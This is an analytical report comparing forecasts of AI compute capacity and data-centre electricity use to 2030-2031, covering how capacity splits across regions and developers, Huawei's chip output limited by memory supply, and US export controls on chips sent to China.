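Even the last row, which covers only AI, is higher than the IEA's total for all data centres. At the growth rates above, accelerated servers in the IEA's Base Case would use about 315 TWh in 2030. With cooling and other equipment, AI would use perhaps 400 to 500 TWh. The two projections for AI therefore differ by a factor of between two and six. The gap would be wider if the 370 GW covered only chips or IT equipment.

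McKinsey's scenarios are much closer to the IEA's. AI accounts for about 70% of the data-centre capacity McKinsey projects for 2030, so the 156 GW of AI capacity in its central scenario implies about 223 GW in all, almost three times the roughly 80 GW of 2025. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, or nearly 70% of that year's capacity. At the same load, they would use about 1,350 TWh in 2030 in McKinsey's central scenario, well above the IEA's figure, and about 1,060 TWh in its constrained scenario. The IEA's central projection is close to McKinsey's constrained scenario, in which investment hardly grows after 2026.

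#### Starting points and growth rates

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that AI's energy demand will grow 1.6-fold a year and reach 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030, although elsewhere it allows for more than 2%. The IEA forecasts world consumption of 33,600 TWh that year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so 1.2% is about 400 TWh. That is similar to the AI part of the IEA's projection, but only because Epoch AI's starting point is much lower, about 38 TWh in 2025. Growth of 1.6-fold a year multiplies consumption by more than ten in five years, whereas the IEA expects it to triple.

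To remove this effect, the last column of the next table applies each projection's growth to the same baseline, 30 GW at the start of 2026.

| Projection | Growth of AI capacity or electricity over five years | Result from 30 GW (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 3-fold | 90 |
| McKinsey, constrained | 3.5-fold | 105 |
| McKinsey, central | 5-fold | 150 |
| McKinsey, accelerated | 7.6-fold | 230 |
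| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 10.5-fold | 315 |
| Europe 2031 | 12.3-fold | 370 |

Epoch AI's projection once looked as cautious as the IEA's but is now close to Europe 2031's. Epoch AI's 1.2% figure is based on a starting point that chip sales have since exceeded.

#### Where forecasters really disagree

The remaining spread, from threefold growth to twelvefold, comes mostly from different views about bottlenecks. The IEA puts most weight on slow-moving parts of the energy system, along with memory and packaging. Europe 2031 attributes its slowdown mainly to a shortage of EUV machines, which it expects to take effect later. Europe 2031 also projects that AI will add about 2,100 TWh of electricity demand by 2030, equal to almost two-fifths of the 5,400 TWh by which the IEA expects total world consumption to grow between 2025 and 2030. The IEA projects that all data centres will account for less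 than a tenth of that growth.

Recent growth supports the higher projections. The computing power of chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If power per H100e keeps falling by 16% a year, that is roughly 2.1-fold annual growth in gigawatts. The IEA's satellite tracking shows almost the same rate, with the capacity of the newest type of AI data centre more than tripling in 18 months, or growing at least 2.1-fold a year. If AI's electricity use only triples by 2030, its growth will have averaged 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

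Chips already sold make that slowdown harder to accept. The 60 GW estimated for the end of 2026 would use about 370 TWh a year at 70% load, close to the 400 to 500 TWh that the IEA's figures imply for AI in 2030. Either much of this equipment will wait for power or run at a low load, or operators will retire old chips quickly, or the IEA's projection is too low. It seems most likely that the projection is too low, but the evidence is indirect. The 60 GW estimate is based on 50 million H100e, which is itself an extrapolation. Nobody measures the electricity use of all data centres worldwide, so the IEA has to model even current consumption, and it has asked technology companies to disclose more.

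Forecasts also differ on energy efficiency. *AI in 2030* projects that installed computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year and energy use 1.6-fold, so the energy needed per unit of computing would fall by about 30% a year. Pilz and co-authors measured a decline of about 25% a year in leading systems, and Dean's forecast implies 16%. With the same growth in computing power, energy use would multiply over five years by 10 at the rate in *AI in 2030*, by 15 at the rate Pilz and co-authors measured, and by 27 at Dean's. Two forecasts with the same number of H100e in 2030 could therefore differ by a factor of more than two in the power required.

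Demand is harder to estimate than either of these. According to the IEA, model providers reported that revenue rose fivefold and active users threefold over the year to April 2026. That growth would support the higher scenarios if it lasted, but much of it comes from uses that barely existed two years ago. Investors and lenders have to judge, before the power lines are ready, whether it will last, and their judgment will decide how much of the $3 trillion in commitments becomes working data centres.

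## How is future compute divided among countries and companies?

A world total is of little use to a national grid operator or ministry without an estimate of how much will be in its own country. Forecasters multiply the world total by an assumed share, add up the projects announced by companies and governments, or estimate every other region first and assign the remainder to one country. Europe 2031, whose compute forecast dates from June 2026, uses all three methods. The table shows its figures converted into gigawatts and shares of its 373 GW total.

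| Region | Method | GW in 2031 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assumed share | 56 | 15% |
| Europe | Sum of known and announced projects | 21 | 5.6% |
| Rest of the world | Assumed share, supported by a list of projects | 41 | 11% |
| United States | Remainder | 255 | 68% |

### Multiplying a total by a share

The assumption that China will have 15% of the world total comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. Multiplying a world total by an assumed share is the quickest method, but any error in the total carries over to the country's figure. If the world total were the 156 GW in McKinsey's central scenario, the same 15% would give China 23 GW instead of 56 GW, even though China's power lines and chip factories are the same in both calculations.

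The share also has to be in the same unit as the total. Europe 2031's figure for China is in gigawatts. If Chinese chips still needed 2.5 times as much power per H100e in 2031, 15% of the gigawatts would be about 7% of the computing power.

### Adding up announced projects

Europe 2031 bases its forecast on a database of existing and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 MW, compiled from press releases, newspapers and Epoch AI's records. The data centres' combined capacity is about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031. Most of today's capacity is in the Nordic countries. In the forecast, France has 37% of the European total by 2031, or nearly 8 GW, while Norway and Germany have 9% each. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of what they have announced.

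A list of announced projects usually overstates compute in the next few years, because some projects will open late or never, and understates it in later years, because developers have not yet announced everything they will build. Europe 2031 acknowledges both errors and expects them to partly cancel out. But because they affect different years, the forecast can be wrong along the way even if its final figure is right.

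That may explain why the forecast has Europe's share rising to 8% in 2028, then falling to just above 5% in 2031. On the world path reconstructed earlier, 8% at the end of 2028 would be 16 GW, eight times Europe's capacity two years before. Europe would then add only 5 GW in the next two years, while the world added about 170 GW to reach 373 GW. Developers have probably yet to announce most of what they will open in 2030, since they have little reason to build that fast and then almost stop.

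*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, adds up the planned AI clusters in an Epoch AI database. In the paper's *Accessible Data*, the European Union's total rises ninefold during 2028, from about 280,000 to 2.6 million H100e, and then by only 1% through 2030. This has the same shape as Europe 2031's path, but it is weak confirmation because Europe 2031 used the same database as one of its sources.

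As in Britain, developers elsewhere have asked for far more power than they are likely to use. According to the IEA (2026), requests to connect large users to the grid in Texas grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, with data centres making up about three-quarters of them. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA concludes that project pipelines alone are not a reliable guide to future demand.

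Europe's share also depends on the world total, even though the list of projects does not. The same 21 GW would be 5.6% of 373 GW but 13% of McKinsey's 156 GW. Fewer European projects would probably go ahead if the world built that little, but the falling share in Europe 2031 results as much from its high world total as from European policy.

### Projects outside the United States, China and Europe

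Europe 2031 supports its 11% for the rest of the world with a list of gigawatt-scale announcements in six countries.

| Country | Announced projects (GW) | Total (GW) | Share of 373 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| India | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.3% |
| South Korea | 3, 1 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Canada | 2.4, 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 0.9% |
| Brazil | 1.5, 1 | 2.5 | 0.7% |
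| All six | | 23.6 | 6.3% |

An 11% share requires 41 GW, so the listed projects fall about 17 GW short. Existing data centres supply roughly 4 GW of that shortfall. This estimate uses customs data since 2022, which place about 18% of the world's AI compute outside the United States and China, or 13% without Europe's 5%, at the start of 2026. Europe 2031 forecasts further capacity from projects of several hundred megawatts in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan. The 11% is therefore well above what the listed projects support but slightly below the current 13%, which may include chips since smuggled to China.

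If companies build only half of the named capacity, the result depends on what happens to the chips.

| Case (GW and share) | United States | China | Europe | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 255 (68.4%) | 56 (15.0%) | 21 (5.6%) | 41 (11.0%) |
| Half of the named projects, and the US takes the spare chips | 267 (71.5%) | 56 (15.0%) | 21 (5.6%) | 29 (7.8%) |
| Half of the named projects, and nobody installs the spare chips | 255 (70.6%) | 56 (15.5%) | 21 (5.8%) | 29 (8.1%) |
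| Half of all additions in Europe and the rest of the world, and the US takes the spare chips | 283 (75.9%) | 56 (15.0%) | 12 (3.1%) | 22 (6.0%) |

The American share changes by only two or three percentage points in the middle rows, but the rest of the world loses more than a quarter of its capacity. The last row may be closest to current trends. According to customs data, 78% of new compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026. If that continued, the country would have about 77% of the world total in 2031.

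#### The Gulf

The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi is the largest single project on the list. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it in May 2025, with a first phase of 1 GW. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, reported that the government now plans to spread most of the project over several sites and may put some of it underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine whether the changes would affect the cost or timetable.

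*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that two first-phase buildings, for the first 200 MW, were complete. They are not yet in service; Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the facility as entering commissioning, the testing stage before operation. After 19 months, G42 has put up buildings for 4% of the planned capacity. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to add 1.2 GW a year.

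If only the first phase opens by then, the world total will be about 1% lower, but the effect on the region will be large. The IEA puts the Middle East's pipeline at almost 10 GW, and the gigawatt-scale projects alone are about ten times the region's installed capacity. A regional forecast therefore depends on two or three decisions, which a smooth growth rate does not show.

#### India and South-East Asia

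Three forecasts for India appeared within four months of each other. They cover all data centres, including those that run no AI.

| Forecast | Starting capacity (GW) | Capacity in 2030 (GW) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, July 2026 | 2.2 (2025) | 12 | 5.5-fold |
| Indian government, September 2026 | 1.57 (August 2026) | 8 | 5.1-fold |
| Crisil, November 2026 | About 1.5 (implied) | 7.5 (March) | 5-fold |

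The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts 50% more data centre capacity in India (IANS, *India’s data centre capacity likely to surge 40 pc annually*, 2026) than the government does (IANS, *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030*, 2026). Most of the gap comes from the starting points. The two forecasts have similar growth factors, which are also close to the ratings firm Crisil's (IANS, *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030*, 2026). Wood Mackenzie's figure for 2025 is higher than the government's for August 2026, so the two must be counting different sets of buildings.

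*India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026) reports that Wood Mackenzie expects AI-dedicated capacity, which is only part of the 12 GW total, to grow from 275 MW to about 6.5 GW. That would be somewhat more than the 5 GW of Indian projects on Europe 2031's list. India's share of the world's AI capacity would double, from just under 1% of 30 GW to 1.8% of 373 GW. If AI took the same proportion of the government's 8 GW, India would have 4.4 GW. Wood Mackenzie says power reliability has overtaken land as the main constraint.

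The IEA reports proposals for more than 6 GW of data centres in South-East Asia, led by Malaysia. Many of Indonesia's projects are at an early stage, and Singapore, which paused new data centres in 2019, has invited applications for only 200 MW. Even if every project in the region opened and ran only AI, together they would supply about a third of the 17 GW missing from Europe 2031's list.

### Giving one country what remains

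The American figure in Europe 2031 is simply 100% minus the other shares, so it absorbs all their errors. Suppose China's share could be wrong by 5 percentage points, the rest of the world's by 4 and Europe's by 2. If those errors were independent, the American share would be uncertain by

√(5² + 4² + 2²) ≈ 6.7 percentage points.

That is small compared with a share of 68%. The bigger problem is that a forecaster can calculate a remainder without identifying any sites, power plants or buyers for it. Europe 2031 lists projects for Europe and for six countries elsewhere, but it has no comparable list for the 255 GW that it leaves to the United States.

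The IEA's Base Case, from April 2025, projects that annual data-centre electricity use will grow between 2024 and 2030 by about 240 TWh in the United States, 175 TWh in China, 45 TWh in Europe and 15 TWh in Japan. The totals in the next table are derived from these increases and the IEA's growth percentages. The last column assumes that Europe 2031's capacity runs at 70% load.

| Region | IEA, all data centres in 2030 (TWh) | Share | Europe 2031, AI only (TWh) | Ratio |
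|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 425 | 45% | 1,560 | 3.7 |
| China | 278 | 29% | 343 | 1.2 |
| Europe | 109 | 12% | 129 | 1.2 |
| Rest of the world | 133 | 14% | 251 | 1.9 |

The IEA's figures include conventional computing, so the gaps for AI alone would be wider everywhere, but most of the disagreement is about the United States. Europe 2031's American figure of 255 GW is what remains of its world total after other countries' shares are subtracted. If that total is too high, nearly all the excess may be in the American figure. An American grid planner should therefore look for separate evidence that the country could power that many chips.

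The Federal Reserve's count of planned clusters gives a very different division. By the end of 2030, the United States would have 41 million H100e, the rest of the world 32 million and the European Union 2.6 million. The count excludes China because too little information about its plans is available. The American share is 54%, compared with 80% in Europe 2031 when China is excluded there too. Part of the difference comes from how the regions are defined, since Europe 2031 includes Britain and Norway in Europe, while the Federal Reserve includes them in the rest of the world.

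de Soyres and colleagues warn that the count is not a forecast, and the numbers bear this out. At its current share of about 72%, the United States would already have 36 million of the roughly 50 million H100e sold by the end of 2026. The count would then allow it hardly any growth in four years. Hyperscalers can keep buying chips without announcing a named cluster for 2030, whereas governments that want to attract investors announce large projects early. In mid-2025, among clusters that already existed, the American share outside China was 83%. The fall to 54% probably says more about who announces plans than about where the chips will go.

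### If Europe aimed for 15%

Europe 2031's epilogue describes an alternative in which Europe adopts a much more ambitious compute policy in 2026 and reaches 15% of the world's compute by 2031. That would be 56 GW, 35 GW more than in the default forecast. At $32–42 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost $1.1–1.5 trillion. It would likely go to the Nordic countries, France and Iberia for their low-carbon power, and to old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that still have large grid connections.

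The world total stays the same in this branch because Europe 2031 assumes that chip makers already produce close to their maximum. Europe's extra chips therefore come out of everyone else's supply. The United States' share falls by about 9 percentage points, China's by about 1.5, and the rest of the world's by a little. China loses less because it increasingly relies on its own chips. The published losses add up to at least 10.5 points, more than Europe's gain of 9.4, so they can only be approximate.

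The assumption fits 2026 well. Memory makers have sold out, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% during the year. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

The assumption fails if something other than chip supply is the limit. If finished chips are sitting in American warehouses until a grid connection is ready, a European site with spare power can use them without reducing the American capacity in use. The assumption also fails if demand weakens and factories can take more orders. It is less reliable for later years, because large European orders placed now could persuade suppliers to build factories that open before 2030.

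If the extra 35 GW came entirely on top of the existing forecast, the world would have 408 GW, and Europe would have just under 14% of it. The American share would fall from 68% to 62%, even though the United States would still have all of its 255 GW.

A target expressed as a share also doesn't specify how much Europe has to build. If the world has 156 GW, 15% is 23 GW, barely more than the capacity planned in Europe's announced projects. A target in gigawatts or H100e would at least set a fixed amount.

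### Concentration among AI developers

A few companies decide where much of the world's compute goes. In his forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean divided the world's AI compute by owner and then by user. He expected the share used by developers to roughly triple by the end of 2027. The table compares his figures with shares calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, assuming that 16 million H100e were running.

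| Developer | Dean, end of 2024 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Google's AI development | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's AI development | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| All five | 21% | 38% | 65% |

The increase has two sources in Dean's forecast. Microsoft and Amazon build data centres quickly because OpenAI and Anthropic need them, and Google and Meta shift most of their own chips to AI development from other work, such as recommending videos and posts. The proportion of Google's chips used for AI development rises from around 30% to 90%. Smaller users get a smaller share, which falls from 23% to 11% for the rest of the United States. The forecast names OpenAI as the leader only as an illustration. Its figure for xAI looks too high, because Dean assumes that the company uses only chips it owns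 and puts its share of ownership at 9%.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of operating compute at the end of 2025, depending on how long new chips take to enter service. As a share of all chips sold, the estimate is just under 9%. These figures exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by a quarter.

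A developer's share grows when its compute grows faster than the world's:

share after *t* years = current share × (developer's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)^*t*

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. They would have 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five. Well before they reached 80%, they would run short of other users' capacity to take over, and could grow only as fast as chip makers increased the world total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI investment to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

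Recent evidence supports rising concentration, though perhaps less than Dean expected. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give OpenAI and Anthropic 5–6 GW each at the end of 2026, or 8–10% each of a world total near 60 GW. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI internally forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, it is slightly more than the 10 GW Dean projected for the leading company. But the world may have about 125 GW by then, twice Dean's total, so OpenAI's share would be around 10%, or 13% if its 12 GW excludes cooling. Either share is lower than Dean's figures imply for the leading company.

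This concentration makes national totals less predictable. All five developers are American, and whether a gigawatt-scale site has a tenant can depend on a single contract. If a country expects 3 GW from one such site, an average growth rate does not capture the risk that the site will have no tenant.

### One data centre in three national totals

Dean expected owners outside the United States and China, including Europeans, to hold only 5% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Europe 2031 places more than 16% of the world's compute outside those two countries in 2031. Both figures can be right, because American companies own many of the data centres in other countries.

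Suppose an American hyperscaler opens a 1 GW data centre in France and rents 0.7 GW to OpenAI and 0.3 GW to European companies. The full 1 GW is French if capacity is assigned by location, and American if it is assigned by ownership. If it is assigned by use, 0.7 GW is American and 0.3 GW is European, based on the developer's nationality. If use is instead based on the customers' nationality, and a third of OpenAI's work at the site is for Europeans, Europe's share rises to about 0.53 GW.

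| Measure | What a government gains | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Tax revenue, legal authority over the site, and a say over its power use and safety | New chips, access to the models, and a guaranteed share of the capacity |
| Ownership by its companies | Influence over who gets scarce capacity, where to expand and when to replace chips | Control over power supply and law where the site stands |
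| Use by its companies or public services | The economic benefit, without having to supply the electricity | Security if the owner ends the contract or a foreign government intervenes |

In an emergency, a government has the most power over data centres on its own territory, because it can send officials to the site. But chips age quickly, and if the owner stops replacing them, the host country will have an outdated data centre within a few years. At the Abu Dhabi campus, the American government had influence over the compute even before the first buildings were ready. According to The Straits Times, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for access to American chips.

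Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026) describes a joint project between the Indian conglomerate Reliance and Meta in Gujarat. The project will add 168 MW to the capacity located in India, but how much of it Indian companies and agencies can use will depend on the contract.

The distinction between location and ownership also weakens one of Europe 2031's main arguments, that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a large share of the world's compute. The forecast counts European data centres by location, and it expects American companies to build some of the extra capacity in the 15% branch. If American companies owned half of Europe's compute in that branch, Europeans would own only 7.5% of the world's total. The starting point for China's share, by contrast, comes from a database of chip owners. A Chinese company's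 data centre in Malaysia could therefore be counted in both China's share and the rest of the world's. The American share, which is calculated as the remainder, would then be too small by the same amount.

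## How far could China's capacity grow by 2030?

Europe 2031 assumes a single figure of 15% for China. The amount of compute behind that figure depends on memory factories that are still expanding and on export rules that the United States changed as recently as November 2026. Chinese companies get compute by buying chips made in China, importing foreign chips that Washington and Beijing both permit, smuggling others, and renting capacity in data centres abroad. Domestic chips look like the safest source, but they still depend partly on foreign memory and machines.

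### What Huawei is making in 2026

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of China's domestic AI chips. Epoch AI's September 2026 model of the company's output gives a median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Huawei's average chip is less than a sixth as fast, so the gap in computing power is wider: 880,000 H100e against 23 million, or just under 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, its share reaches only 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

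Epoch AI based the estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100, as Epoch AI does, and assigns the rest of the total to the older 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
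| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign memory therefore supports about 43% of this year's computing power, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Chinese firms had bought roughly 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect around the start of 2025. Huawei designed its 950PR chip to cope with the shortage. The chip handles the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's input, and which depends more on computing speed than on fast memory.

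The newer 950 also rates lower than the 910C, at 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.8. Much of the 910C's silicon reportedly came from TSMC, which Huawei reached through a shell company. The 950 relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of about 665. Huawei probably chose smaller dies because a defect then ruins less silicon. Moving production to China has so far made each chip slower by this measure.

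### How memory becomes chips

For the years after the stockpile, Epoch AI starts from the wafers that Chinese memory makers devote to HBM:

Huawei's output in H100e = (wafers × usable gigabytes per wafer × Huawei's share ÷ gigabytes per chip) × H100e per chip

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, supplies most of the wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM in late 2025, and expects that rate to reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these forecasts as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

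The 2026 figure of 120,000 H100e can be roughly reconstructed. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would produce 360,000 in a full year, and a quarter of that is 90,000. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's output, for the equivalent of 76,500 wafers. The model converts these into 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, so each wafer must yield about 300 usable gigabytes, enough for three chips. At half an H100e per chip, that makes 120,000 H100e.

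Epoch AI then varies the supply of memory:

| Memory supply | Year | Huawei's output (million H100e) | Comparison with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 0.12 | 0.5% of its 2026 output |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | Just under 1 | About 1% of its 2028 output |
| Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | 11 | About 11% of its 2028 output |
| Optimistic expansion of Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 | 12–18% of its 2028 output |

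The smuggling variant is a stress test. Epoch AI calls it implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte. The 2030 variant is a rough calculation. It assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, against published estimates of around 1.4 million, and devotes 30% of them to HBM. It also assumes that Huawei doubles the speed of its chips with each generation and fits 384 gigabytes of memory in each chip. With 1.4 million wafers a month and the other assumptions unchanged, the result would be 8 to 13 million H100e.

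The percentages for later years depend on Nvidia's growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, which is about the total for the whole industry if Dean's assumptions are extended beyond 2027. If Nvidia made only half that, Huawei's 1% would become 2%. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would add to the national total, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes memory remains the tightest limit through 2028, so a shortage of processor wafers or packaging would push Huawei's output below these figures.

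### Why more memory closes only part of the gap

Epoch AI also breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | About 200 | About 100 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

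The 200-fold gap is wider than the 26-fold gap between this year's actual outputs because it leaves out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR.

China's memory disadvantage shrinks by a factor of almost seven in two years, but the total compute gap only halves because Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in compute per gigabyte of memory. A 950DT with 96 gigabytes provides half an H100e, so Huawei uses about 190 gigabytes per H100e, while Nvidia uses about 70. By 2028 Nvidia will mostly be making the Rubin Ultra, a much faster chip that may have less memory than the company first planned. Each extra gigabyte would then give Huawei only a ninth as much compute as it gives Nvidia.

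The factor of 9 is uncertain because it depends on the Rubin Ultra's memory capacity. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. At 512 gigabytes and the same speed, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would fall to roughly 4.5 times and the total gap to about 50 times.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data. On this measure, its output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth matters most for running agents, so H100e probably understates how well Chinese chips could serve them.

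### How much exports could change

Imports could change China's total compute faster than domestic chip production could. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, examined a proposal to sell China the B30A, a version of Nvidia's B300 with half the speed at about half the price. Its report, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, gives nine scenarios for the compute that the US and China would each gain in 2026.

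The scenarios assume that American companies design chips worth 26.1 million H100e that year and that China makes 0.63 million itself. American buyers take three-quarters of whatever does not go to China, and their allies take the rest. If *s* is the share of planned American output that goes to China, and factories cannot make more to compensate,

US advantage = 0.75 × 26.1 × (1 − *s*) ÷ (0.63 + 26.1 × *s*).

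If factories can make extra chips for China, American buyers lose nothing and the factor (1 − *s*) drops out.

| Policy in 2026 | Share of planned output to China | US advantage if supply can expand | US advantage if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0% | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Nvidia sells cautiously | 16% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells heavily | 28% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
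| All American designers sell heavily | 45% | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

(IFP's text gives 31% for one of the cases in the last row, but only 45% reproduces its result of 1.6.)

The first few percent of American chips to reach China reduce the advantage most, because China's own output is so small. Smuggling 4% of American chips cuts the advantage from 31 to under 12. The last row is an extreme case, since Google and Amazon would have to start selling China the chips they mostly keep for their own clouds.

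### What the two governments have allowed

Washington did not license the B30A, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip with the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. In January 2026, a new rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists conditions including that the Chinese buyer screen its customers and that the chips be independently tested in the United States.

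The Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for China from December 2025 through May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent's licences covered 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. The approved chips include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. But the records, which a House committee released in November, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

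Few of these chips arrived. In July a Commerce official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also restricting purchases. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Chinese firms had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

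Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000 to $50,000, Nvidia sold 48,000 to 80,000 of them, less than a tenth of the number approved. That fits reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 each.

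The next table uses IFP's method to show how much depended on those shipments. It keeps IFP's figure for American output but raises Chinese production to 1.1 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei increased by a quarter to account for other designers. It counts every licensed chip as one H100e and assumes that supply can expand.

| Licensed chips that reach China in 2026 | US advantage without smuggling | US advantage with 4% smuggled |
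|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (roughly what Nvidia shipped) | 17 | 9 |
| 879,000 (all that Washington approved) | 10 | 6 |
| 3.4 million (all that companies requested) | 4 | 4 |

The year so far most resembles IFP's scenario of a ban with smuggling, even though there was no ban. The requests alone amounted to three times China's domestic production. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

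Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

#### Rented capacity

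Until November 2026, Chinese firms could rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, notes that this access had no customer caps, even for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that cloud providers did not publish the volume. That volume is the largest unknown in any estimate of the compute China uses.

A rule that took effect on 19 November now restricts these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting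 GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Linked data centres count as one, and the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

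The rule would lower China's share of compute if compute is counted by who uses it, but not if it is counted by where the chips are. It may also limit what Chinese firms can do with the H200s that Beijing told them to keep abroad.

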